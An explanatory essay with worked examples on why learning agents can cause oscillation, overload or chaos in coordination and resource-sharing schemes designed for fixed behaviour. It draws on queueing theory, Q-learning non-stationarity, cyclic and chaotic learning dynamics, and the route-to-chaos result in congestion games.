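# Why learning agents can destabilise coordination and resource-sharing schemes designed for fixed behaviour

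## What static schemes assume and what learning agents change

Computer networks, power grids, fisheries and markets all need rules for dividing something scarce among many users, such as routing tables, bandwidth protocols, quotas, prices and auctions. The designer of such a rule has to assume something about how users will respond to it, and the simplest assumption is that they will keep responding as they do now. A static scheme is a rule for coordinating users or dividing a resource that was designed on that assumption. A learning agent is a program that changes how it makes choices based on the rewards or penalties it has received. When learning agents use a static scheme, they can cause oscillation or overload, exploit the rule, or exhaust the resource, even though the rule stays the same. Learning can also be harmless or improve the outcome, depending largely on how fast the agents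 learn, how similar they are and how old their information is.

### A rule for two servers

Suppose a controller splits incoming jobs between two servers by a rule tuned on last month's demand. The logs show an average of one job arriving per second. The slower server can finish 0.4 jobs a second and the faster one 0.8. A queueing study, *Response time in a pair of processor sharing queues with Join-the-Shortest-Queue scheduling* (2024), works through these numbers. The obvious rule gives each server a share in proportion to its speed, so a third of the jobs go to the slower server and two-thirds to the faster. Each server is then busy 83% of the time, and a job takes 10 seconds on average. The slower server's share can vary only between 0.2 and 0.4. Above 0.4, jobs reach the slower server faster than it can finish them, and below 0.2 the same happens at the faster one. The overloaded server's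 queue then grows without limit.

Although the two servers are equally busy, their response times differ. In the standard model of such a queue, the average response time is one divided by the spare capacity, which gives 15 seconds on the slower server and 7.5 on the faster one. The controller works only as long as few users act on that difference. Users could do so by, for instance, marking a job as one that only the faster server can run. Once more than 40% of the jobs meant for the slower server are marked this way, the faster server receives jobs faster than it can process them, even though total demand is the same as last month. The designer could not have seen this problem in last month's logs, because nobody was marking jobs then.

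The same study finds much shorter response times when the controller sends each job to the server with the shorter queue. Engineers would call that rule dynamic because it reacts to the queues, but it is still a static scheme if its designers took the users' behaviour as given.

### Four assumptions

The controller depends on four assumptions that designers of very different schemes also make. The most basic is that users respond by a fixed rule. Under Internet bandwidth protocols, for example, senders share a link tolerably well as long as they all cut their rates in the prescribed way when packets are lost.

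Designers also assume that users choose independently. An electricity supplier might have 10,000 customers, each with a one-in-ten chance of running a heater at a given moment. If they decide separately, about 1,000 heaters run at once, and the total hardly ever differs from that by more than 100, so capacity for 1,100 heaters looks safe. If the same program controls all the heaters and reacts to the same signal, all 10,000 can run at once.

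A road charge that rises with traffic is designed for price-takers, meaning drivers who treat the charge as given and ignore their own effect on it. A single driver cannot change the charge, but a company that routes thousands of cars can. Its software may learn to hold cars back until the charge falls.

The remaining assumption is that past data describe future behaviour, as when a water authority sets this year's quotas from last year's use. Load balancing, which divides jobs among servers, has well-studied examples. *Dynamic Load Balancing with Tokens* (2018) uses as a benchmark a "best static" rule, which evens out the load across servers as far as fixed probabilities allow, but requires the designer to know the arrival rate of each type of job. In *Self-Learning Threshold-Based Load Balancing* (2020), the dispatcher uses a threshold for the number of tasks in each group of servers. If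 the threshold is below the actual load, nearly every group exceeds it most of the time, and the dispatcher falls back on random routing, which is highly inefficient. Drifting demand is enough to cause these problems, even if users don't learn. Learning users add a further problem, because a new rule, once in force, changes the behaviour that the data recorded.

### How a reinforcement learner works

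Reinforcement learning is a common way to build an agent that adapts. The program gets no examples of correct choices. It tries something, receives a number that measures how well the attempt went, and adjusts. A sender in the two-server system could do this with two stored numbers, its estimates of the response time on each server. For each job it picks the server with the lower estimate, measures how long the job took, and moves that server's estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

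new estimate = old estimate + α × (measured time − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the agent moves its estimate toward each new observation. If the old estimate is 10 seconds and the job took 15, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a new estimate of 10.5, and a learning rate of 0.5 gives 12.5. A small learning rate averages out unusually fast and slow jobs, but the agent then adjusts slowly to a real change. A larger rate speeds up that adjustment but also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance variation, since at 0.5 the latest job makes up half of the estimate.

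A sender that always picks the server with the lower estimate can get stuck on the worse one. One unlucky job may push the better server's estimate above the other's, and the sender then avoids that server and never collects the measurement that would correct the mistake. Agents therefore need exploration, which means sometimes trying options that do not currently look best to learn about them. A common method is to choose at random some of the time, say once in every twenty choices. This does little harm to a lone agent, but when many agents share the servers, their random choices become part of the load that the others are measuring.

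For larger problems, engineers replace the two numbers with a neural network that takes in a description of the situation, but the loop is the same.

### Online learners, frozen policies and growing prompts

An agent that keeps running this loop while in use is an online learner. A frozen policy is a decision rule learned in training that does not change in use. It may still react to queues and prices, but always in the same way, so a designer can in principle test it like any other fixed rule. Introducing it can disrupt a scheme tuned to the users it replaces, but after that one change the designer is again dealing with fixed behaviour.

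Most large language models today are deployed with frozen weights, meaning that the numerical parameters set during training stay the same while people use the model. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers train, freeze, evaluate and then deploy a model, and produce new versions in separate steps. According to the paper, continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models as of January 2026.

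The distinction between frozen policies and online learners is less sharp than this suggests. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, says that it turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, updates all the model's weights, checks the result on test suites and deploys it, all in about five hours. In an account of an earlier model, Cursor says that most providers release new models only every few months. Composer is a frozen policy for a few hours at a time, but over a week it behaves more like an online learner that updates in large steps. Because its users share one model, their copies change more or less together.

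Language-model agents can also adapt without changing their weights, because their prompts grow. In *PARL* (2025), a method for using a language model as a decision-maker, the prompt begins with a description of the task and then gains the state, action and reward of every step. The same model therefore has a different input at step 100 than at step 1, so its choices may differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this in-context reinforcement learning, as opposed to in-weights learning, where the answer comes from training.

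Researchers disagree about whether such an agent learns from its rewards or only from seeing its past attempts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) showed models their earlier answers with a numerical score for each. Results on number puzzles, creative writing and simulated science tasks improved as the record grew, and performance dropped without the scores, as one would expect of reinforcement learning. In contrast, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, kept the past attempts in the prompt but flipped the scores, randomised them or left them out, and the improvement hardly changed. In a further test with 360 pairings of a coding problem and a model, true scores beat flipped scores, random scores and an empty record in only 14. The models did repeat themselves, and in one experiment, showing a model a set of earlier attempts raised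 the share of its outputs that matched one of them from 16% to 34%.

Kwon and colleagues worked with small and mid-range models, and both teams studied agents working alone, so neither result shows how agents would behave when sharing a resource. The difference would matter there because agents that learn from poor outcomes will leave a congested server, perhaps all at once, while agents that mostly repeat their own past choices may stay on it.

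### Equilibrium, and whether a system gets there

Designers often defend a scheme by pointing to its Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. If many small users can each pick a server in the example above, the equilibrium has 30% of jobs on the slower server. Each server then has 0.1 jobs a second of spare capacity, and jobs on either server take 10 seconds on average, so no user gains by switching. The controller's split, which sends a third of jobs to the slower server, is not an equilibrium because users of that server would gain by switching.

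John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise. But the definition of an equilibrium does not cover how agents reach one. It also considers only one agent changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs fixed, whereas learning agents may all change in the same round. Even without learning, an equilibrium may be unstable. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that a population of identical agents who revise their behaviour by a fixed rule has an equilibrium, and that delay can destabilise it.

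An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. Suppose that once a day users reconsider which server to use, and let x be the slower server's share of the jobs. A function f maps today's share to tomorrow's, and at the equilibrium, x = 0.3, it leaves the share unchanged. Very close to that point, f is nearly a straight line with slope m, so a small deviation d becomes about m × d the next day and about mᵗ × d after t days. This slope is called the multiplier. The equilibrium is stable if the absolute value of m is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. If it is exactly 1, the straight-line approximation is not enough to determine stability.

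Here is the slower server's share after a push from 0.30 to 0.32, for three values of the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.305 | 0.3025 |
| −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.305 | 0.2975 |
| −2 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

At 0.5 the deviation halves every day and stays on the same side. At −0.5 the share overshoots the balance every day, but by less each time. At −2 each overshoot is twice as large as the last, and if the approximation holds that far, the faster server receives 0.86 jobs a second on day 3, more than its capacity of 0.8. The rows have the same equilibrium and differ only in how strongly users respond to an imbalance, which for learning agents depends partly on the learning rate.

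A share must stay between 0 and 1, so its swings cannot keep growing forever. They may settle into a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states that draws the system in from nearby. They may also become chaotic, which means the motion stays bounded but never repeats, and tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. The logistic map, a textbook equation that turns x into r × x × (1 − x), can do either. At r = 3.2, the multiplier at the balance is −1.2, and x ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80 from almost every starting point. At r = 4, the multiplier is −2 and the motion is chaotic. Small differences double at each step on average, so an error of one in a million makes the forecast useless after about twenty steps.

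The multiplier test thus shows that a balance is unstable, but not what behaviour replaces it. The logistic map also involves no learning, and fixed rules like it can cycle or become chaotic. An oscillation among learning agents is therefore not by itself evidence that their learning caused it.

### Strategies as moving parts

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect adaptive agents to spread because systems that adapt in use will have a competitive advantage over those that do not. Hammond and colleagues treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, which is a set of variables together with parameterised equations that govern how the variables change over time. With non-adaptive agents, the variables are the agents' actions and the state of their environment. The agents' strategies are fixed, as are parameters such as neural network weights, and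 together they govern how those variables change. With adaptive agents, the strategies become variables themselves, and learning algorithms, with settings such as the learning rate, govern how they change.

In the two-server system with 1,000 senders of fixed habits, a designer has to track little more than two queue lengths. If each sender also keeps its two estimates, the system has 2,000 further variables, each of which changes in response to the rest of the system. A designer who tested the scheme only on fixed users held those variables constant. The multiplier test still applies, but there is now a multiplier for each independent direction in which the system can deviate, and the balance is unstable if even one exceeds 1 in size.

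How the scheme behaves also comes to depend on the agents' private settings, which its designer does not choose. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Leonardos and Piliouras in which changing how much the agents explore abruptly alters the number and stability of a game's equilibria.

Programs can form a feedback loop without learning, however. A loop needs only that each program's output forms part of the others' input, which can happen under fixed rules. One of the report's examples of feedback is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading algorithms reacted to one another. Later research found that the algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

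The evidence that learning itself can cause instability still comes mainly from small, abstract games and simple algorithms. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, a 2004 study, found periodic, intermittent and chaotic behaviour when agents adapted to one another in such games. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced their work, said that most of the multi-agent dynamics it covers had yet to emerge. Their simplest example is Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. Under modest conditions, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy for a single agent. When several agents with partly conflicting interests use it, it can cycle and never settle.

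## Why each learner faces a changing problem

### What Q-learning guarantees

The guarantee for a single Q-learning agent comes from *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992). The agent moves among a finite number of situations, called states, and picks one of a finite number of actions at each step. The average reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and the action. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

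Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then updates one entry of its table:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in s′ − old Q(s, a))

The update has the same form as the sender's in the two-server example, except that the agent also counts the value of the state it has reached. All other entries do not change.

Watkins and Dayan proved that these estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, after which the agent can identify the best action in every state. The proof requires that rewards are bounded, that the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also shrink over time so that they add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in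 *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, explain that the infinite sum lets the agent overcome a poor start, while the finite sum of squares lets its estimates settle. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine that the agent writes each step on a card and stacks the cards in order. They define an artificial game that replays steps from this deck, and show that the agent's Q-values equal the best values obtainable in that game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and probabilities approach the real ones, and so the Q-values approach the true values, but only if all the cards describe the same process.

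### How other learners break the guarantee

When agent B shares the environment with agent A, the next state depends on what both of them do. Agent A sees only the average over B's choices:

P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here P(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of moving from state s to s′ when A does a and B does b, and π_B(b | s) is the probability that B does b in state s. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) uses this form for one agent's problem with any number of other agents, and averages the rewards in the same way.

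The environment's rules, P, stay fixed. If B follows a frozen policy or a fixed rule that responds only to the current state, π_B is fixed too, so A has an ordinary single-agent problem and the guarantee applies. If B learns online, π_B changes, and A's transition probabilities change with it. This change over time in the problem an agent faces is called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that A's expected return can change even if A's policy and the environment both stay the same.

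Suppose A and B each send one job per round to one of two servers, and a job's delay equals the number of jobs on its server. If B uses server 1 in 80% of rounds, A learns that its average delay is 1.8 on server 1 and 1.2 on server 2. Then B, which is also learning, cuts its use of server 1 to 20%. A's average delay on server 1 is now 1.2, but its estimate is still 1.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further job A sends to server 1 removes a tenth of the remaining error on average. After ten such jobs, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the error is left, and A's estimate is about 1.41.

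Those ten jobs may take a long time to arrive, because A has been avoiding server 1. If A picks a server at random once in every twenty rounds, those random picks send it to server 1 only once in every forty. A uses server 2 in nearly every round, so its estimate for that server climbs quickly from 1.2 towards the new true cost of 1.8. A therefore soon learns that server 2 has become worse, but takes much longer to learn that server 1 has improved.

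At a learning rate of 0.5, ten jobs would leave only 0.1% of the error, but chance variation in B's choices would then give A's estimate a standard deviation of about 0.23, compared with 0.09 at a rate of 0.1. The theorem's shrinking rates, which let a lone agent settle, make an agent among other learners respond more and more slowly to changes in their behaviour. If A had averaged 100 jobs on server 1 before B changed, ten more would leave 91% of the error.

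Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. Foerster and colleagues note that agents have often done well in practice when each runs Q-learning separately and treats the others as part of the environment. This can work if each agent tracks the others' gradual changes.

### Why stored experience goes stale

Tracking becomes harder when agents learn from old data. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, normally keeps a replay memory of past steps and trains on random samples from it. This steadies training and lets the network learn more from each observation. But suppose A's memory holds 1,000 jobs on server 1, of which 900 date from before B's change. Their average cost is 1.74, and training on them for longer will not bring A's estimate closer to the true cost of 1.2.

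Earlier researchers had kept the memory short or switched it off, which meant they needed more data. Foerster and colleagues instead weighted each record by the probability of B's recorded action under its current policy, divided by the probability of that action when the record was made. In the example, an old record in which B also used server 1 gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and one in which B used server 2 gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted average cost of the old records is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 1.2, which is correct. However, these weights can vary enormously, and they are only approximate when agents see only part of the state. A second method gives the network a "fingerprint" with each record, a small amount of information that indicates the record's age. Both methods made replay usable in a combat task from the video game StarCraft, where each unit learned separately.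 The weighting method requires access to every other agent's past and present policies, which the researchers had because they were training all the agents themselves.

Changing behaviour can also mislead people who monitor the agents. To test whether one agent influences another, analysts sometimes use transfer entropy, which measures how much the first agent's past helps to predict the second's behaviour. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied such a test to pairs of agents that had never shared an environment. When the data included the period when the agents' behaviour was still drifting, the test falsely detected influence in almost 100% of pairs. Holding exploration constant reduced the false alarms to 23.5%. An operator who finds such a link between learning users therefore can't assume that they are reacting to one another.

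### Cycles and chaos in fixed games

An agent that lags behind the others could still catch up if they eventually stopped changing. In some games they never stop, even though the rules stay the same. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, give a two-player example in which the player whose turn it is can keep the turn or send it to the other. If player 2 keeps, player 1 does better to send. Player 2 then does better to send too, so player 1 does better to keep. Player 2 then does better to keep, and the cycle repeats.

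The game's only equilibrium in unchanging strategies requires both players to randomise, with player 1 sending two-thirds of the time and player 2 five-twelfths. Zinkevich and colleagues studied value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates all the Q-values from the known rules of a game. They proved that the standard versions cannot find this equilibrium, partly because Q-values contain too little information to identify it. Two games can have the same Q-values at equilibrium but different equilibrium strategies. In 26% of randomly generated games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the versions they tried settled on unchanging strategies. Value iteration is a planning calculation, so these results do not directly describe agents that learn while in use, but many multi-agent learning methods are built on it.

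Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, found chaos in rock-paper-scissors between two reinforcement learners. Each agent kept a slowly fading total of what each move had earned, and played moves with higher totals more often. A win was worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie an amount that could differ between the players. When a tie was worth 0.5 to one player and 0.025 to the other, their strategies followed a limit cycle. When the second player's tie reward was −0.365 instead, the strategies became chaotic. Chaos appeared over a significant part of the range of tie rewards examined, although in some games that were close to zero-sum the agents could reach equilibrium. The paper's equations describe average behaviour when agents play many rounds between small updates, so they leave out the chance variation that real learners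 face.

Czechowski and Piliouras (2022) proved in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* that a broad family of learning rules can cycle but cannot become chaotic if each player has two options and at most one other player affects its rewards. Shared servers generally do not meet this condition, because everyone on a server affects everyone else's rewards. Chaos can also occur in large populations choosing between routes.

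### Cooperation that lasts two million steps

A system of learners can also look settled for a very long time before it starts to oscillate. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two Q-learning agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent always gets more in a single round by defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The agents use Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/T). A higher temperature T makes the choice more random.

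In one run with a discount factor of 0.8, one agent began by cooperating 90% of the time and the other 70%, and they soon appeared to settle on mutual cooperation. After about two million steps, cooperation collapsed, and the agents eventually fell into an oscillation that continued indefinitely. Goll and colleagues call the cooperative phase metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but is not a true equilibrium. A tester who looked only at the agents' choices during a trial of one million steps would have seen no sign of the coming collapse.

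Earlier mathematical models had predicted that such agents would settle within a few hundred steps, whatever their discount factor. They assumed that an agent updates the values of all its actions at every step. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken, so the value of a rarely used action can stay out of date for a very long time. The new model updates each action's value at an average rate proportional to how often the agent takes that action, and it reproduces both the long cooperative phase and the oscillation.

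The oscillation begins when one agent, say agent 2, defects almost all the time. It underestimates the value of cooperating, and because it rarely cooperates, it corrects this estimate slowly. As the estimate rises, agent 2 cooperates more. This increases agent 1's rewards, and since agent 1 defects more often than it cooperates, its estimate for defection rises faster than its estimate for cooperation. Agent 1 then almost stops cooperating. Agent 2's rewards fall, which quickly lowers its estimate for defection, and it cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats.

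Whether the agents settle into steady behaviour depends on their settings. At a temperature of 1, the model has an equilibrium in which both agents cooperate about 23% of the time. With a discount factor of 0, the agents settle there. Once the discount factor passes about 0.75, the largest multiplier exceeds 1 in magnitude, the equilibrium becomes unstable and a limit cycle appears around it. This happens because the discount factor adds expected future rewards to the value of both actions. At 0.8, the addition is four times the best average reward currently available. When the other agent changes its behaviour, both values need a large correction, and the value of the less-used action is corrected late. Updating in large batches, or correcting for how often each action is used, can reduce the problem, but Goll and colleagues regard these methods as treating the symptoms, because each agent's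 environment is still changing.

### A hundred agents sharing five computers

These games have only two players and no scarce resource to share. In *Adaptive Load Balancing*, Schaerf, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) simulated 100 agents that sent jobs to five computers with capacities of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10. Each computer divided its capacity equally among its current jobs, so it became slower for everyone as more agents used it. Each agent had data only on how long its own past jobs had taken, and demand varied over the week.

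Each agent estimated the time per unit of work on each computer and updated the estimate after every job. A setting w, much like a learning rate, controlled the weight of the latest result. The agent chose a computer with probability proportional to that computer's estimated time raised to the power −n. At n = 4, a computer that seemed twice as fast as another was 16 times as likely to be chosen. At n = 20 or more, the agent almost always used the computer with the best record.

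Learning helped when conditions changed. When demand varied at random, the best fixed assignment of agents to computers took 69.2 seconds per 1,000 units of work, and well-tuned learning rules did better. When the computers' capacities changed as well, the best fixed assignment took 118.6 seconds, while the learners did only slightly worse than before. Agents that explored more needed to give more weight to recent results, because discovering a change is of little use to an agent that barely updates its estimates.

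Agents that always chose the computer with the best record could keep avoiding a fast computer after it had become the better choice again, like the sender that avoids a server after one unlucky job. If a busy period drove them to a slower computer, they would stay there when demand fell, because their record of the fast one dated from the busy period.

Agents who explore would notice that the fast computer had recovered. They pay for this information, but others can benefit from it. Schaerf and colleagues tested 90 agents with w = 0.3 and n = 4 alongside 10 agents with a different rule, and measured the average seconds per 1,000 units of work for each group:

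| Rule used by the other 10 agents | Time for the 90 | Time for the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the computer with the best record (n = 20) | 65.2 | 59.7 |
| Give less weight to new results (w = 0.1) | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Ask all computers for their current load | 62.3 | 47.2 |
| Always use the largest computer | 65.5 | 55.8 |

The 10 agents did better than the other 90 in every case. Those that always used the computer with the best record benefited because the 90 kept trying alternatives, which took load off the crowded computers. If everyone had followed that rule, everyone would have done worse. The agents that asked for the current load also helped the other 90, because their choices evened out the load. A designer who tests a learning rule only in a population of identical agents will therefore miss both how much agents can gain by deviating and how that affects everyone else.

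Sharing information did not improve the results. Schaerf and colleagues put agents into groups of between 2 and 20, whose members averaged their estimates before each choice. The groups did badly with the settings that had worked best for separate agents. The averages changed slowly, and members sent their jobs to the same computers because they had the same estimates. After the settings were retuned, the groups did as well as separate agents, but no better. The experiment tested only this simple form of sharing. Agents that asked about current load did well, which suggests that fresh information is more useful than a pooled record of the past.

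### Training agents together

Engineers who control all the agents can avoid some of these problems during training. They could treat the whole group as a single agent, but 100 agents each choosing among five computers have 5¹⁰⁰ possible combined actions, a number with 70 digits. A common compromise is to train the agents centrally but run them separately. During training, a shared program evaluates each agent's choices using information about what all the others saw and did, so it can distinguish changes in other agents' behaviour from changes in the environment. Each agent learns a policy that needs only its own observations, and the engineers can freeze these policies before use.

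Another approach is for each agent to model the others. Foerster and colleagues describe an earlier method, hyper Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the other agents' policies from their behaviour and treats those estimates as part of the state. This makes the problem stationary but much larger, and it may be too large to learn when the other agents are neural networks. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more recent work on learning at several speeds at once and on adapting quickly when a teammate's policy suddenly changes.

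These methods are much less useful when the agents belong to different owners. Two companies that share a server have little reason to give each other their agents' policies and training records, and each can replace its agent without warning. If only one company trains its agents together and freezes them, they may still meet another company's online learners, which were not part of that training. Modelling the other agents requires less cooperation, but an agent that sees only its own costs, as in the load-balancing experiment, has little to build a model from. If both companies' agents model each other, each agent's adjustments make the other's model out of date. An agent can detect changes without access to anyone else's policy, but only after they have affected its own results. Until then, it will keep choosing servers based on the other agents' old behaviour.

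## How simultaneous learning overshoots a balanced split

### Why route choice should settle

In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss, so someone always has a reason to change. Choosing between two roads or two servers seems more stable, because all the users want to avoid crowding and anyone who leaves a crowded option for an emptier one also makes the split more even.

Game theorists call this a congestion game. Each user picks from shared resources, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many users pick it. Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. They have a potential function, a single number for the whole system that falls whenever one user lowers their own cost while everyone else's choices stay the same. It is the sum, over all resources, of the cost each user would face on joining if users joined one at a time.

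Ten drivers choose between two roads, A and B, and the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. With seven drivers on A and three on B, the potential is (1 + 2 + … + 7) + (1 + 2 + 3) = 34. If one driver moves from A to B, her delay falls from 7 to 4, and the potential falls by the same amount, to 31. If another follows, his delay falls from 6 to 5 and the potential falls to 30. The split is now even, and nobody gains by moving.

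When one driver moves, the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's own cost. The drivers can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so the potential cannot fall forever, and when no single move lowers it, the drivers have reached a Nash equilibrium. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, call this result common knowledge but note that it requires exactly one agent to move in each round.

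If several drivers move at once, each of them has worked out the gain on the assumption that the others stay. With seven drivers on A, all seven can see that moving would cut their cost from 7 to 4. What happens next depends on how many act on it:

| Drivers who move from A to B | New split | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 and 3 | 34 |
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 31 |
| 2 | 5 and 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 and 6 | 31 |
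| 4 | 3 and 7 | 34 |
| 5 | 2 and 8 | 39 |
| 7 | 0 and 10 | 55 |

Two moves would balance the roads. Four, twice as many as needed, would leave the potential unchanged, and more than four would raise it. If all seven drivers move, everyone pays 10, and in the next round all ten have a reason to go to A.

### A model with two routes

How likely is an overshoot like this when the users are learners who adjust their choices gradually? Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, answered this for a large population choosing between two routes. The total demand is N, and each user is a negligible part of it. If a share x of the traffic takes route 1, the costs of the two routes are

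c₁ = k₁Nx and c₂ = k₂N(1 − x)

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that set how steeply cost rises with traffic. At equilibrium the two costs are equal, which happens when x = b = k₂/(k₁ + k₂). This balance does not depend on N. It also has the lowest total cost of any split, so a designer who looked only at the equilibrium would find nothing to improve.

The users learn by the multiplicative weights update, a standard algorithm in machine learning and game theory. Each user keeps a probability for each route. After every round, the user multiplies each route's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's cost, where ε is a learning rate between 0 and 1, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. At ε = 0.05, a cost of 10 multiplies a route's probability by about 0.60 and a cost of 20 multiplies it by about 0.36, so the lower-cost route gains probability after rescaling.

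In the model, every user learns the cost of both routes after each round, and all users have the same probabilities. The share of traffic on route 1 is then equal to each user's probability of choosing it, and the next round's share is

x′ = x(1 − ε)^c₁ / [x(1 − ε)^c₁ + (1 − x)(1 − ε)^c₂]

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − ε)^c₁ leaves only the difference between the costs, c₂ − c₁ = (k₁ + k₂)N(b − x). With a = (k₁ + k₂) × N × ln(1/(1 − ε)), the rule becomes

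x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

When route 1 has more than its balanced share, the exponential is above 1 and the share falls; when it has less, the share rises. The users therefore always move in the right direction, and whether they overshoot depends on how far they move.

### The threshold

The size of the move is easiest to see in the odds, x/(1 − x). The update multiplies the odds by exp(−a(x − b)), so their logarithm falls by a(x − b) each round. Near the balance, a small deviation d in the share changes the logarithm of the odds by d/(b(1 − b)). A deviation d therefore becomes d − ab(1 − b)d in the next round, which gives the multiplier

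m = 1 − ab(1 − b)

Users start to overshoot the balance when ab(1 − b) exceeds 1. When it exceeds 2, the multiplier is below −1 and the overshoots grow, as when more than four drivers moved in the example. The balance is therefore unstable once

a > 2/(b(1 − b))

The number a combines demand and learning rate. For a small learning rate, ln(1/(1 − ε)) is close to ε, so doubling the demand has nearly the same effect as doubling the learning rate. A population that settles at one level of demand can start to oscillate at a higher one, even if no user changes how they learn. For any fixed learning rate, however small, the balance becomes unstable at some level of demand.

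If costs are normalised so that k₁ + k₂ = 1, the thresholds are:

| Share on route 1 at the balance | Threshold for a | Demand at ε = 0.05 | Demand at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 156 | 796 |
| 0.7 | 9.5 | 186 | 948 |
| 0.9 | 22.2 | 433 | 2,211 |

These units of demand depend on the normalisation. With an even split, one more unit of traffic adds 0.5 to the cost of its route. If engineers widened both roads so that each unit added only 0.25, the threshold would double. Growth in demand is therefore dangerous only if capacity does not keep up. The danger comes sooner if costs rise faster than linearly with traffic. Chotibut and colleagues also studied costs proportional to a power p of the traffic, for which a grows with N to the power p. With p = 4, doubling the demand multiplies a by 16.

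### A run above the threshold

Suppose that the balance is an even split and a = 12, which at a learning rate of 0.05 means a demand of about 234 units. The multiplier is then −2. At the balance every user would pay 58.5. The run below starts with 55% of the traffic on route 1:

| Round | Share on route 1 | Cost of route 1 | Cost of route 2 | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 64 | 53 | 59 |
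| 1 | 0.40 | 47 | 70 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 80 | 37 | 67 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 22 | 95 | 81 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 106 | 11 | 97 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 8 | 109 | 102 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 109 | 8 | 102 |

The potential in this model is proportional to the average cost, and both rise each round until the swings reach their full size. The share then alternates between about 0.07 and 0.93. Chotibut and colleagues proved that, for an even split with a above 8, the system settles into such a two-round cycle from almost every starting point. At a = 12, the average cost is about 74% higher than at the balanced split. As a grows, the two ends of the cycle approach 0 and 1, and the average cost approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible value.

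Users who don't learn can overshoot too. Suppose they follow a fixed policy that sets the logarithm of the odds to −a(x − 0.5), where x is the share in the last round. They react to costs as strongly as the learners do, but set their probabilities afresh each round instead of adjusting the previous ones. The multiplier at an even split is then −a/4, so the balance is unstable above a = 4, half the learners' threshold. The learners are steadier because their earlier probabilities carry over into the next round. In both cases, the overshoot happens because many users react strongly to the same information at the same time.

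### Why the averages look healthy

In the two-round cycle, the average share on route 1 is (0.07 + 0.93)/2 = 0.5, exactly the equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues proved that this holds for every value of a and b, and for any starting share strictly between 0 and 1. The proof is short. Each round lowers the logarithm of the odds by a(x − b), so after T rounds

(sum of all the deviations x − b) = (starting log-odds − current log-odds)/a

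The share never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the right-hand side stays bounded however long the system runs. Dividing by T gives the average deviation, which must shrink to zero as T grows. If the users had given older costs less weight, the average share would not have to match the balanced split exactly.

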